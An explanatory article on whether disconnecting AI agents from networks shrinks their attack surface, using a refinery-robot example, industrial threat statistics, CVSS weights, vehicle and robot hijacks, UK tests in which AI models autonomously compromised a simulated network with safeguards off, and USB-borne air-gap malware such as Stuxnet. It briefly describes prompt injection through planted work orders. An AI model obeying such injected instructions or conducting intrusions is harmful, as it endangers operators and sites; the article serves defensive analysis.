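# Does disconnecting an AI agent from networks reduce its attack surface?

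## What an attack surface is, and what disconnecting takes away

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, through software tools or a machine's motors, with little human direction between steps. Examples include a program that reads and pays a company's invoices and a robot that walks around a refinery looking for leaks. Most agents use a network for at least some of their work, and anyone who can reach the network can try to reach the agent. One old remedy is to cut the connection. Militaries, stock exchanges and power stations have long kept their most sensitive computers off the internet, and the operator of an AI agent can do the same.

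How much protection disconnecting an agent gives depends on how many ways into it remain, how likely an attack through each one is, and how much harm that attack would do. Most of the danger may lie in a single way in, so an operator with ten to close might remove most of the danger by closing that one, or leave most of it by closing the other nine.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, which its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.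 The ordinary vocabulary of cybersecurity is therefore a reasonable place to start.

NIST's glossary defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker could get in, "cause an effect on" the system, or take data out. Including effects matters for machines that sense their surroundings, because a person who hangs a misleading sign in front of a robot may change where it goes without getting into the system.

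An attacker compromises an agent by damaging its integrity, confidentiality or availability. An agent loses integrity when an attacker changes what it does, for example by making the refinery robot report a leaking valve as sound. It loses confidentiality when an attacker obtains data it holds, such as plans of the site, and availability when it stops working. Disconnection protects confidentiality more than the other two, because stolen data has to leave the system before a thief can use it, whereas a robot can misreport a valve or stop working without any data leaving it.

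### Degrees of disconnection

"Disconnected" covers several arrangements, and they stop different traffic.

The mildest form of disconnection is to filter egress, the traffic leaving a system. The agent stays on the internet, but a firewall lets it send data only to destinations the operator has approved. This stops most outward traffic. If the firewall also refuses connections that begin outside, it stops most inward traffic too. Data still flows both ways between the agent and the approved destinations, since requesting a web page brings the page back.

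An agent on a private network exchanges data only with the organisation's other machines. This stops direct traffic to and from the internet, but an attacker who gets into one of those machines still has a route to the agent. Falco (2020), in *Death by AI*, proposed such a network for the autonomous machines of a whole city. His first reason was that air-gapping them from the internet could increase an attacker's work, though he called it "not foolproof by any means" and pointed to earlier attacks that had succeeded. The paper is a design proposal and does not test how much the work increases. It also shows how loosely people use the term "air gap", because vehicles, drones and power equipment from many makers would share Falco's network. Each machine would lose its link to the internet but keep its links to perhaps thousands of others.

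A system operates offline when it has no live network connection, even if it connects at other times. While it is offline, no network traffic passes in or out. When a robot docks to upload its logs, for example, traffic can pass both ways again. Many devices that used to have no network connection, including cars and thermostats, now connect for short periods like this. A computer with its cable unplugged may also still be connected through Wi-Fi without its owner realizing it.

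A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. NIST's *Data Diode* entry also calls it a "unidirectional gateway", which NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes as a combination of hardware that physically cannot send anything back to the source network and software that copies databases and imitates servers and devices. A diode's protection depends on its direction. A diode pointing outward, from the agent to a control room, lets staff watch the agent and blocks all inward network traffic. If it points inward, it admits work orders and updates, including malicious ones, but prevents the agent or an intruder from sending anything out over that link. A site that needs data to flow both ways must build two paths. GCSB's *19.4. Diodes*, part of the New Zealand government's information security manual, says that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make an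 attacker's task much more difficult.

A full air gap is physical separation from all outside networks, wired and wireless. It stops network traffic in both directions at all times, but data still gets across. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems across which data moves only by hand, under human control, such as when a person carries a disk across a room. People who run air-gapped systems still have to bring in software and take out results, so manual transfer is part of the design. The glossary also separates outside attacks from inside attacks, which come from people who have permission to use a system but use it in ways its owner has not approved. An air gap does little to stop insiders because they already have access to the system.

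These arrangements run only roughly from weak to strong. An air gap that staff cross every morning with USB drives may admit more than an outward-pointing diode on a machine that seldom needs new data. An organisation can also go further than any of these arrangements and have no agent at all. The cyber agencies of five countries raised this option in joint guidance, which ASD's ACSC in Australia wrote with its partners and CISA (2026), the US cyber-defence agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, which may carry less risk than an agent.

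### Measuring an attack surface

Counting the ways into a system is a poor measure of its attack surface, because a locked maintenance hatch and an open Wi-Fi connection each count as one. Michael Howard of Microsoft made the first informal attempt at a better measure by listing the Windows features that attackers often used, giving each a weight and adding up the weights. He and two colleagues applied this method to seven versions of Windows, using twenty such features, and found that Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface. This matched how the versions had fared against internet worms such as Code Red and Nimda. But the weights relied on the intuition of Windows experts. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) report that when they tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose weights and ended up counting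 every feature equally.

Their own metric starts with how data moves into and out of a system. A method is a piece of the system's code that a user or another program can run. An entry point is a method through which data comes in from outside, and an exit point is one through which data goes out. Attackers use channels, such as network sockets, to reach these methods and send or receive data items, such as files. A data item is untrusted if an attacker could have written it.

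An attacker can send data to a system indirectly, by writing to a file that the system reads later. Manadhata and Wing therefore count a method that reads a configuration file as a direct entry point, just like a method that a remote user calls. By their definition, a computer with no network still has an attack surface if it opens files from elsewhere.

Each method, channel and data item then gets a weight, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of gaining access to it. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), which builds on the metric, summarises how this works in software. For a method, the damage potential is its level of privilege, so code that runs with full administrator rights scores higher than code that runs as an ordinary user. For channels and data items it depends on their type. Effort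 comes from the access rights that an attacker must first acquire. The weights are summed separately for each kind of resource, which gives three numbers:

$$\left(\sum_{\text{methods}}\frac{\text{damage}}{\text{effort}},\quad \sum_{\text{channels}}\frac{\text{damage}}{\text{effort}},\quad \sum_{\text{data items}}\frac{\text{damage}}{\text{effort}}\right)$$

Manadhata and Wing use these numbers only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one operating system. A connected and a disconnected version of the same robot are similar enough to compare this way. The numbers don't measure how many errors the code contains, and Manadhata and Wing state that a system with few vulnerabilities can still have a large attack surface. Disconnection can shrink the attack surface while leaving more errors in the code, because it removes channels but also tends to delay patches.

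*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software can reduce a system's attack surface but may not make its owner any safer. More recent work tries to supply the missing information. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* keeps the ratio of damage to effort, adds data from public catalogues of known software flaws, and produces a score between 0 and 1. *Measuring Security in 5G and Future Networks* (2025) applies a similar scheme of entry points, channels and data to mobile networks. It treats the radio interface as an entry point and scales its exposure by the share of devices in a cell that might be hostile. This scaling is useful for thinking about disconnection, which mostly changes who can reach a system and leaves its code as it was.

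### An inspection robot, connected and disconnected

Suppose the refinery robot has a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a satellite positioning receiver. Its planner, an onboard language model, reads the day's work orders and decides where to go and what to examine. Technicians plug into a maintenance port, and the maker issues updates every month. The table lists the ways in and the one way out for this robot, both when it is connected and when it is behind an air gap.

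| Point on the attack surface | Connected | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Network radio and remote-control service | Open to anyone who can reach the network | Gone |
| Work orders and documents for the planner | Arrive by network | Arrive on a USB drive |
| Monthly updates | Arrive by network | A technician carries them in |
| Maintenance port | Open to a person beside the robot | The same, with more frequent use |
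| Camera | Takes in whatever is in view, written words included | The same |
| Lidar | Accepts laser light from its surroundings | The same |
| Satellite positioning receiver | Accepts radio signals from beyond the fence | The same |
| Parts, software and model weights before delivery | Suppliers can alter them | The same |
| Logs and images (way out) | Leave by network, at once | Leave on a USB drive, when someone collects it |

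Eight ways in become seven. Anyone who judged disconnection by this count would think it close to useless.

The network entry has a high weight because it combines high damage with low effort. The remote-control service can drive the robot, and an attacker can try it from another continent. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of expert workshops, calls network access a key enabler of attacks on autonomous systems for this reason. The maintenance port may allow even more damage, but an attacker has to get past the gate and stand next to the machine to use it. So the weighted sum for channels falls steeply when the radio is removed. The sum for data items hardly changes, and could rise, because work orders, updates and logs now all travel as files on a drive instead of over a network with its own checks.

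A satellite receiver is not normally considered a network connection, and a robot that has one can still meet the usual definition of an air gap. Yet the receiver constantly takes in radio signals from outside. Like a data diode pointing inward, it lets data in but not out.

Two rows of the table also depend on where the planner runs. Many connected robots could send their questions to a language model on a distant server. Without the connection, the model has to run on the robot or on a computer at the site, and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, have to be stored there too. Disconnecting can then add a little to the attack surface, because a thief who steals a robot with the model on board gets the model as well.

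Topcu and colleagues also list sensors, audio, training data and the supply chain, which are most of the remaining entries in the table. They write that suppliers in many locations increase the attack surface "by orders of magnitude". That is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is a fair warning about the supply chain, the entry that a buyer can see least of.

### Live connections and self-contained attacks

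An attack through any of these ways in may need a live connection, meaning a link that the attacker can use while the attack is running, for instance to send commands or receive stolen data. A self-contained attack can run without one once it has been delivered.

An intruder who takes over the remote-control service and steers the robot needs a live connection throughout, so an air gap stops that attack. A malicious program on a USB drive that wipes the robot's storage is self-contained, so an air gap affects only how it reaches the robot. The same is true of prompt injection, in which someone places text or images in material that an AI model reads so that the model treats them as instructions. If a work order contains a false instruction that the planner can carry out with the equipment on board, the planner doesn't need a network to act on it.

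Many attacks happen in stages, and disconnecting may block only some of those stages. Malicious software might arrive on a drive and search the robot's files without a network, but then need a connection to send out what it found. Disconnecting the robot would not prevent the intrusion, but it would block the theft, at least until somebody carried the drive back to a connected computer.

Sensor spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a sensor accepts as a true measurement, is harder to classify. An attacker who imitates a positioning satellite has to keep transmitting and stay within range, so the attack depends on a kind of link while it runs. Disconnecting the robot does not cut that link, so spoofing belongs with the self-contained attacks when judging disconnection, although a guard patrolling the fence might stop it.

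Without a connection, attackers cannot look around inside the system, correct a mistake or send a second version, and they may have to plan for a machine they have never seen. These limits raise the effort needed to do a given amount of damage, though probably less for AI agents than for older machines. A conventional program on an isolated controller does only what its writer foresaw, whereas a language-model planner that accepts a false instruction can work out the local details itself, so the attacker needs to know less in advance.

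A live connection also helps the defender. Topcu and colleagues note that most autonomous systems are networked partly for remote maintenance, monitoring and upgrades. An operator who removes the link cannot stop a misbehaving robot remotely, and may not learn of the problem until someone sees the robot in person.

### A worked example

The risk of compromise is not proportional to the number of ways in, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in one year an attacker has a 20% chance of compromising the connected robot through the network, a 2% chance through each of carried media, a corrupted update and the supply chain, and a 1% chance through the sensors.

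Security engineers would draw this as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. In Shirey's terms the root is an OR-node: success along any one branch is enough. The robot gets through the year safely only if every branch fails. If $p_i$ is the chance of compromise by route $i$, the chance that this route fails is $1 - p_i$, and multiplying these together gives the chance that all of them fail. The total risk is whatever is left:

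$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

For the connected robot, the product is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.75, so the total risk is about 25%. Disconnection removes the first factor. The third column of figures covers the case where disconnection also delays patches, so known flaws stay open longer to anything a USB drive brings in, and the risk from carried media rises to 5%.

| Route (invented yearly chances) | Connected | Disconnected | Disconnected, late patches |
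|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Carried media | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Updates | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Supply chain | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Sensors | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any route | about 25% | about 7% | about 10% |

Disconnecting the robot closes one route in five and removes nearly three quarters of the risk. Late patches add back some of that risk, but the robot is still much safer than it was.

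The result depends heavily on the 20% network risk, though. If the operator had already filtered the connection well enough to reduce that risk to 3%, the connected robot's total would be a little under 10%, practically the same as the disconnected robot's with late patches. So although an air gap is much safer than an open connection, it may add no protection over a carefully managed one.

The formula assumes that the routes are independent, so that failure on one doesn't change the chance of success on another. They probably aren't, since a determined enemy may try several routes in the same year, and a single flaw may be reachable both by network and from a file. This matters little for the comparison, because with the same figures for each route, the total can never be more than their sum or less than the largest of them. The connected robot's total is therefore between 20% and 27%, still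 above the range of 2% to 7% for the disconnected robot with prompt patches.

The calculation also gives every compromise equal weight. If an operator mainly fears a leak of site plans, disconnection helps more than the table suggests, because someone now has to carry the data out by hand. It helps less if the main fear is the robot driving into a pump, since a self-contained attack can still cause that.

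A more serious weakness is that the figures stay fixed when the network is removed. Someone who attacks thousands of systems at random will move on to another target, but an attacker who wants this particular refinery will put the same effort into the remaining routes, and their percentages will rise. In the example, carried media, updates and the supply chain would each have to rise from 2% to about 9% before disconnection gained nothing. Past incidents are an uncertain guide to whether that would happen because, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* observes, attackers may use a part of the attack surface that they have so far left alone.

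## How many recorded attacks arrive over a network

The 20% network risk in that example was invented, and there seems to be no good public figure for AI agents to replace it. The closest substitute comes from an antivirus company that has for years counted threats to industrial computers, the Windows machines that run or supervise equipment in factories, power stations and large buildings. These computers resemble the refinery robot's surroundings more than an office laptop does.

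### Blocked threats on industrial computers

Kaspersky's industrial research team, ICS CERT, reports every quarter on the share of industrial automation computers where Kaspersky software blocked at least one threat. Its *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) breaks that share down by where the threats came from.

| Source of the blocked threat | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Lowest region | Highest region |
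|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 7.88% | 7.61% | Northern Europe, 3.82% | South Asia, 10.35% |
| Email | 2.59% | 2.84% | Northern Europe, 0.52% | Southern Europe, 6.45% |
| Removable media | 0.26% | 0.24% | Australia and New Zealand, 0.04% | Africa, 1.11% |
| Network folders | 0.03% | 0.02% | Australia and New Zealand, 0.00% | East Asia, 0.11% |
| Any source, known or not | 19.6% | 19.15% | Northern Europe, 8.1% | Africa, 27.9% |

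The total was similar in the next quarter, at 19.17% for July to September, and the internet remained the main source, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: количество промышленных киберугроз в мире выросло сразу в шести секторах* (2026).

On these figures, threats from the internet reached about 32 times as many machines as threats from USB drives and discs. An air gap cuts off three of the four named sources (internet, email and shared network folders), which make up about 98% of the sum of the four figures. This is a strong statistical case for disconnection, and the best one.

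The evidence is weaker than 98% suggests, though, because the four sources add up to only 10.7% of machines, while the total is 19.15%. So at least 44% of the affected machines had a threat that Kaspersky assigned to none of the four. The true proportion is higher if some machines met threats from two sources, because the sum counts those machines twice. The table shows only that about 40% of affected machines met a threat from the internet, so the network's real share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them.

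One recent outbreak suggests what the unknown part may contain. In the third quarter, the share of affected machines in East Asia rose by 5.37 percentage points to 27.2%. IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026) relays Kaspersky's explanation that much of the rise came from XRed, a malicious program that gives its operators remote control and also spreads through infected files. People had apparently opened infected files already stored on their computers. Many of those files may have first arrived over a network, since XRed often travels through file-sharing services. Disconnecting the computers last summer would have stopped the operators from controlling them remotely, but it would not have removed the infected files.

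### What the counts leave out

The figures cover only threats that Kaspersky's software recognised and stopped. Kaspersky counts each computer once per source, whether the software stopped one bad web page or a thousand infected files. Nobody knows how many of these threats would have done harm.

Many of these attacks happen to people browsing the web. The most common category in the second quarter was malicious scripts and phishing pages, on 5.42% of machines, followed by web addresses on the company's blocklist, on 4.31%. A robot that never opens a browser would meet few of these even if it were online, so the internet figure probably exaggerates how much disconnecting would protect it. But an AI agent that searches the web for its work does open pages, and it may open far more of them than a person would.

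The data exclude machines without Kaspersky's software and probably many air-gapped ones, since a computer's records must reach the company to be counted. The low figure for removable media therefore comes mostly from machines that attacks could reach more easily by other routes, and it does not measure how often USB drives infect computers that have no other connection.

The electric power industry has the highest figure for removable media of any industry in the report, 0.43% on average and 1.34% in East Asia. Isolation might explain this, since power companies have good reasons to isolate their control systems, and people then have to carry more drives to them. But the industry also ranks second for threats from the internet, so many of its computers are online, and the figures don't separate these from the isolated ones.

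Such data hardly register rare, targeted attacks. A team that spends a year preparing to sabotage one plant adds a few computers to the count at most, and none if the antivirus software fails to recognise its tools. The count can also fall while the danger rises. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q3 2025* (2025) put the internet figure at 9.76% for the second quarter of 2025. A year later it was 7.61%, the lowest since 2021. Yet the security company Dragos found that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 11% in the third quarter of 2026. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) links them to flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and gateways between an organisation's network and the internet. Antivirus software on a control-room computer would not detect an intruder breaking into a firewall. Both tallies come from companies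 that sell protection to industrial customers, and neither is a random sample, but both indicate that most threats arrive over a network.

### Vulnerabilities and vehicles

Published vulnerabilities offer another way to estimate the network's share. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which most of the software industry uses to rate flaws, has a field called the attack vector, which records how close an attacker must get. It takes one of four values:

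- Network: the attacker can be anywhere that traffic can reach the system from.
- Adjacent: the attacker must be on the same local network or within range of a short-range radio such as Bluetooth.
- Local: the attacker already has access to the machine, or must get somebody to open a malicious file on it.
- Physical: the attacker must touch the machine.

Well over half of published vulnerabilities carry the Network rating, which again favours disconnection. However, a great many of these are in website software that no robot runs. Attackers also never use most published flaws, so the share doesn't measure how many attacks arrive over a network.

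The scoring formula is more informative than the share, because it contains its designers' judgement of how much distance matters. In version 3.1, a flaw's exploitability is

$$8.22 \times \text{attack vector} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{privileges} \times \text{user interaction}$$

and the attack vector is worth 0.85 for Network, 0.62 for Adjacent, 0.55 for Local and 0.20 for Physical. An operator may re-rate a flaw for its own site. If disconnection turns a Network flaw into a Physical one, exploitability falls by about three quarters. If the same flaw can still be reached through a file that a technician carries in and opens, the right value is Local, and exploitability falls by only about a third. These weights are expert opinion, like the ones Howard gave to features of Windows. Still, they put a rough price on the USB drive: it gives back more than half of what the air gap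 gained.

For vehicles, the most quoted tally comes from Upstream, a company that sells security monitoring to carmakers. It classed about 95% of the publicly reported incidents it collected for 2023 as remote and the rest as physical. That figure overstates the effect of cutting a car's internet link, because "remote" here includes thieves who stand near a parked car and copy its key's signal, as well as thefts of customer data from carmakers' own servers. The tally also omits unreported incidents, and a break-in at a carmaker's servers is more likely to reach the news than a tampered cable. Recorded incidents are also few compared with the number of cars on the road. As recently as August 2025, Kaspersky ICS CERT explained why cyberattacks on vehicles had not yet become widespread.

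### Vehicles and robots taken over through their links

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the demonstration, was driving it on a motorway near St. Louis. Through the mobile-phone connection in the Jeep's entertainment system, they worked the wipers and radio and then cut the drive to the wheels. They also disabled the brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

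The same two men had already shown that a similar attack was possible without a network. In 2013 they controlled the steering and brakes of a Ford and a Toyota from a laptop wired into each vehicle. The industry's response was mild because an attacker would have had to sit inside the car. In 2016 they connected to the Jeep by wire and gained more control over it than they had remotely. The harm was therefore possible without the phone link, but the link removed the need to get into the car and put hundreds of thousands of cars within one attacker's reach.

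In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 humanoid and Go2 robot dog. An attacker could take full control of a robot through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up its Wi-Fi, and the compromised robot could then infect others nearby. A robot with Bluetooth on was therefore open to anyone within radio range even if it had no internet access, which is what many owners mean by "offline". A full air gap, with every radio off, would have stopped the attack.

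In February 2026 *The Verge* reported that Sammy Azdoufal, who had only wanted to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, found that he could reach roughly 7,000 others around the world. The servers that the vacuums connect to let him drive them and see through their cameras without going near any of the homes. He could not have done this to a vacuum with no connection to those servers, and an attacker who had to plug a USB drive into each machine could not have reached so many.

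Malicious attackers use the same exposure to target industrial controllers, which open valves and run pumps. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, a security company's research arm, analyses a campaign against control systems exposed to the internet. A controller that was not exposed would not have been a target of this kind. In August 2026 the US agencies CISA and the FBI warned of another campaign, against vulnerable Siemens controllers in industries that include energy and water. Jones's *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (2026) reports that the attackers used AI.

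### Network attacks are getting cheaper

Breaking into a well-defended network used to take skilled people weeks or months, which limited how many targets they could try. That limit is weakening. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body for AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated office network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute did not plant a weak route for models to find, as it had in earlier tests, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

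GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

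Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that affect what an operator should conclude. The institute switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit such work. The network had automated defences but no staff watching it, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided being caught. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started in roughly the same position as an attacker who already has a foothold inside.

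Because of that error, the result is weak evidence about break-ins from the internet. It is better evidence about private networks, where an intruder on one machine has a route to the others. In Zero Energy, the models started with a similar foothold, had no internet access, and completed the attack every time.

Dividing a network internally may still slow intruders down. SANS, a security training organisation, draws on Dragos's 2026 report to argue that intruders moved quickly through networks with few internal barriers, while the same intrusions were slower and "louder" in well-divided ones. Louder intrusions are easier to detect only if someone is monitoring the network, and nobody was in Zero Energy.

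The AI Security Institute has a separate simulation, Cooling Tower, for networks that control machinery, which differ from office networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, though the institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks. Given developments in the months that followed, that failure offers little reassurance.

An intruder who drives a refinery robot into a pump can do the same damage as last year. Reaching the robot over a network now takes less effort, perhaps much less, while getting past the gate with a cable takes about as much as before. At the median cost in this test, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. By Manadhata and Wing's ratio of damage to effort, the network therefore makes up more of the attack surface than it did, and removing it brings a larger benefit. A carefully filtered connection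 could match an air gap in the earlier risk calculation, but it would need to be better than before to do so now.

### If the network route were closed

All these counts come from a world where most targets have a network connection. An attacker who can send an email has little reason to deliver a USB drive, so the small number of USB attacks partly reflects how easy it is to use email instead.

Kaspersky's percentages allow a rough calculation if we treat them as counts of attacks. The three network sources add up to about 10.5%, and removable media account for 0.24%. If one in every 44 network attackers switched to removable media after disconnection, the removable-media figure would double, and an operator relying on the old figure would underestimate it by half. But the total would still fall from 10.7% to about 0.5%, a 95% cut. Disconnection would gain nothing only if practically every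 network attacker switched.

Most attackers who lose the network route won't switch to another one, because they choose their targets at random and will move on. The few who want a particular site are the most likely to switch, and espionage groups have carried their tools into isolated networks on USB drives for years. These attackers could also do the most harm, so the 5% that remains in this calculation may account for much more than 5% of the danger.

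On industrial computers worldwide, threats from removable media fell to their lowest recorded level in the second quarter of 2026. But in Russian government bodies, attacks through removable media rose by 25% in 2026, according to Kaspersky figures in CNews' *Количество кибератак на госучреждения в России через съемные носители* (2026). A count can't show whether those attackers chose USB drives because the network had become harder to use or for some other reason. To find out, someone would have to follow similar sites for several years, some of which disconnect, and look for compromises that the antivirus software missed.

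## How computers kept off networks have been infected

No study seems to follow sites in this way, but investigators have reconstructed a small number of break-ins at isolated sites, and most followed roughly the same course. The attacker first infects a connected computer, often by email, in an organisation that also has isolated ones. When someone plugs a USB drive into the connected computer, malicious software copies itself onto the drive. That person or a colleague then carries the drive to an isolated computer, which runs the malicious software either because of a flaw in the computer's own software or because the person opens something that looks familiar. The malicious software collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the connected computer, software there sends the files to the attacker.

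The attacker does not need to go near the site, because staff carry the drives in and out. A drive that regularly moves between the isolated computer and a networked one works like a very slow network connection. If it makes one round trip a week, the attacker can learn what the isolated computer contains after the first trip, send in a program written for that computer on the second, and have the results about two weeks after the first infection.

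### Seventeen sets of tools

The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known set of tools for attacking air-gapped networks and counted 17, some built 15 years apart. It included only those with a hidden way to pass data between the isolated computer and the attacker without a network, even if data could only travel outward. ESET's researchers used reports by more than ten organisations and reanalysed some of the software. They had no copies of three of the 17, which they knew only from leaked documents.

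All 17 tools ran on Windows, used USB drives to cross the air gap, and were for some form of espionage. Most let the attacker work entirely remotely. In the rarer cases, no connected computer was involved, so someone at the site must have prepared the drive, plugged it in and taken the results away. About half of the tools could only send data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance what to steal. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as collecting files whose names matched a pattern.

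The finding about espionage follows partly from how ESET chose its cases. Software that crossed air gaps and wiped every computer it reached, but reported nothing back, would not have qualified. The count is also a minimum because, as with Kaspersky's figures, isolated computers send no reports to antivirus companies. Several of the tools had been in use for years before anyone exposed them.

Some AI agents are partly protected because all 17 targeted Windows. Many robots run Linux, and none of the 17 could have run on those robots as written. But the technician who services a robot may well use a Windows laptop, and an attacker who controls that laptop can change what the technician loads onto the robot.

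ESET's study also supports the earlier risk calculation's assumption that late patching makes removable media more dangerous. More than three quarters of the tools relied on a few Windows features that ran a drive's contents or tempted a user to run them. Researchers found more than ten critical flaws in one of those features alone over ten years, and a computer without Microsoft's fixes remained vulnerable to them.

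### Stuxnet

At least one of the 17 sets of tools was also used for sabotage. Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that kept its control computers off the internet. The security company Symantec traced the infections to five organisations in Iran, which outside researchers identified as industrial firms, including suppliers to the nuclear programme. An employee or contractor most likely then carried the software into the plant unknowingly, though press reports have also described a recruited insider.

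Stuxnet copied itself from one Windows computer to the next and looked for industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz. On other computers it did little except spread. When it found the right controllers, it recorded normal readings from the machinery, changed the speed of the centrifuges, and played the recording back to the operators' screens, so the plant appeared to be running normally while the centrifuges wore out.

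Stuxnet did not need an internet connection to carry out its sabotage, so the air gap could not stop it once it was inside, though it could contact its makers' servers if it found a connection. The gap did make the attack harder to prepare, because the attackers had to know the equipment in great detail beforehand. Journalists have reported that the attackers tested the software on real centrifuges. Few attackers could do this. *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were responsible, which neither government has acknowledged.

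The software caused limited physical damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated from inspection reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but enrichment continued. The software also spread beyond its target and reached about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, which is how outsiders found it.

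For the refinery robot, the most worrying part of Stuxnet is the false readings. The operators at Natanz relied on what the control system showed them, and a disconnected robot that shows its status only on a local screen gives an intruder the same opportunity to hide. An independent check, such as a person looking at the valve, would expose the deception.

### GoldenJackal and more recent cases

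GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats, is more typical of what most isolated sites should expect than Stuxnet, which is very unusual. In 2024 ESET described two toolsets that the group had built for air-gapped systems. The group used the first against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019, and ESET detected the group's tools there again in 2021. The second appeared repeatedly at a government body in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

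At the embassy, one program put other programs onto USB drives and ran them when a drive reached an isolated computer. A second gave the attackers control of connected computers, and a third collected files and sent them out. In the European attacks, the group had some infected computers gather documents and others pass on instructions or send data out.

ESET does not know how the group got into the first computer at either place. Its account of the embassy attack is also partly a reconstruction. ESET inferred that two further programs existed there, one to infect the drives and one to copy documents onto them from the isolated side, because the rest of the attack would not have worked without them. The reconstruction is plausible because the group used a similar drive-infecting program elsewhere.

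A group backed by North Korea's government now has similar tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One program spread to new computers on USB drives, and another used the drives to carry commands in and stolen data out. The attackers could address a command to one particular computer. Other programs recorded keystrokes, sound and video. Park doesn't name any organisation whose isolated network the group got into, so the campaign is good evidence that the group is prepared to attack such networks but much weaker evidence that it has succeeded.

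A case in Japan shows how hard it can be to establish what a drive did. In June 2026 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported, from leaked documents, that the Ground Self-Defense Force, Japan's army, had used infected USB drives for nearly a year. According to CyberInsider, *Nikkei* found that more than 50 computers were affected, including some used for classified command and control, and that staff noticed only when one computer ran slowly. The drives reportedly arrived in March 2024 during earthquake relief work (Cluley, 2026, *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*).

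The army's own findings, published in September, are less alarming. 三村 (2026) reports in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* that a member of the force had brought in the drive against the rules, and that the headquarters had then entered it in its equipment register. From April 2024, staff used it on systems including some cut off from the internet, and skipped the virus check required each time. The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copied itself, and found no spread to other systems and no leak. The ministry has not confirmed the newspaper's link to China, and the army could not establish where the drive came from.

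If the ministry is right, the air gap failed but the infection did little harm. That is probably the usual result when common malicious software reaches an isolated computer, because most of it is designed to steal passwords or money over a connection that the computer lacks. Many recent USB worms are of this kind. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes the return of one whose servers the police had seized in 2019. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* attributes another worm, SnakeDisk, to a group aligned with China. SnakeDisk runs only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand, so it was probably not meant for computers without a connection.

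### Air gaps that existed only on paper

These attackers all had to cross a real gap, but many industrial plants may still have a network connection that attackers can use. In 2013 the control engineer Eric Byres argued in Communications of the ACM that true air gaps do not exist in ordinary industrial control systems. He wrote that these systems need a steady supply of data, including corrected control logic from consultants, production recipes from the laboratory, software patches and remote help from suppliers. If engineers disconnect the network, he argued, they bring the same data in on laptops and USB drives, which are harder to manage. He noted that Siemens no longer recommended air gaps in its security notices, and that one of its directors had called the completely isolated control system "history".

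Sean McGurk, who had run the US government's cybersecurity operations centre, said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies his teams had never found the control network separated from the office network. They found 11 direct connections on average and as many as 250. Companies that ask the government for an assessment may not be typical, but that alone can't easily explain why the teams found no separated networks in hundreds of assessments.

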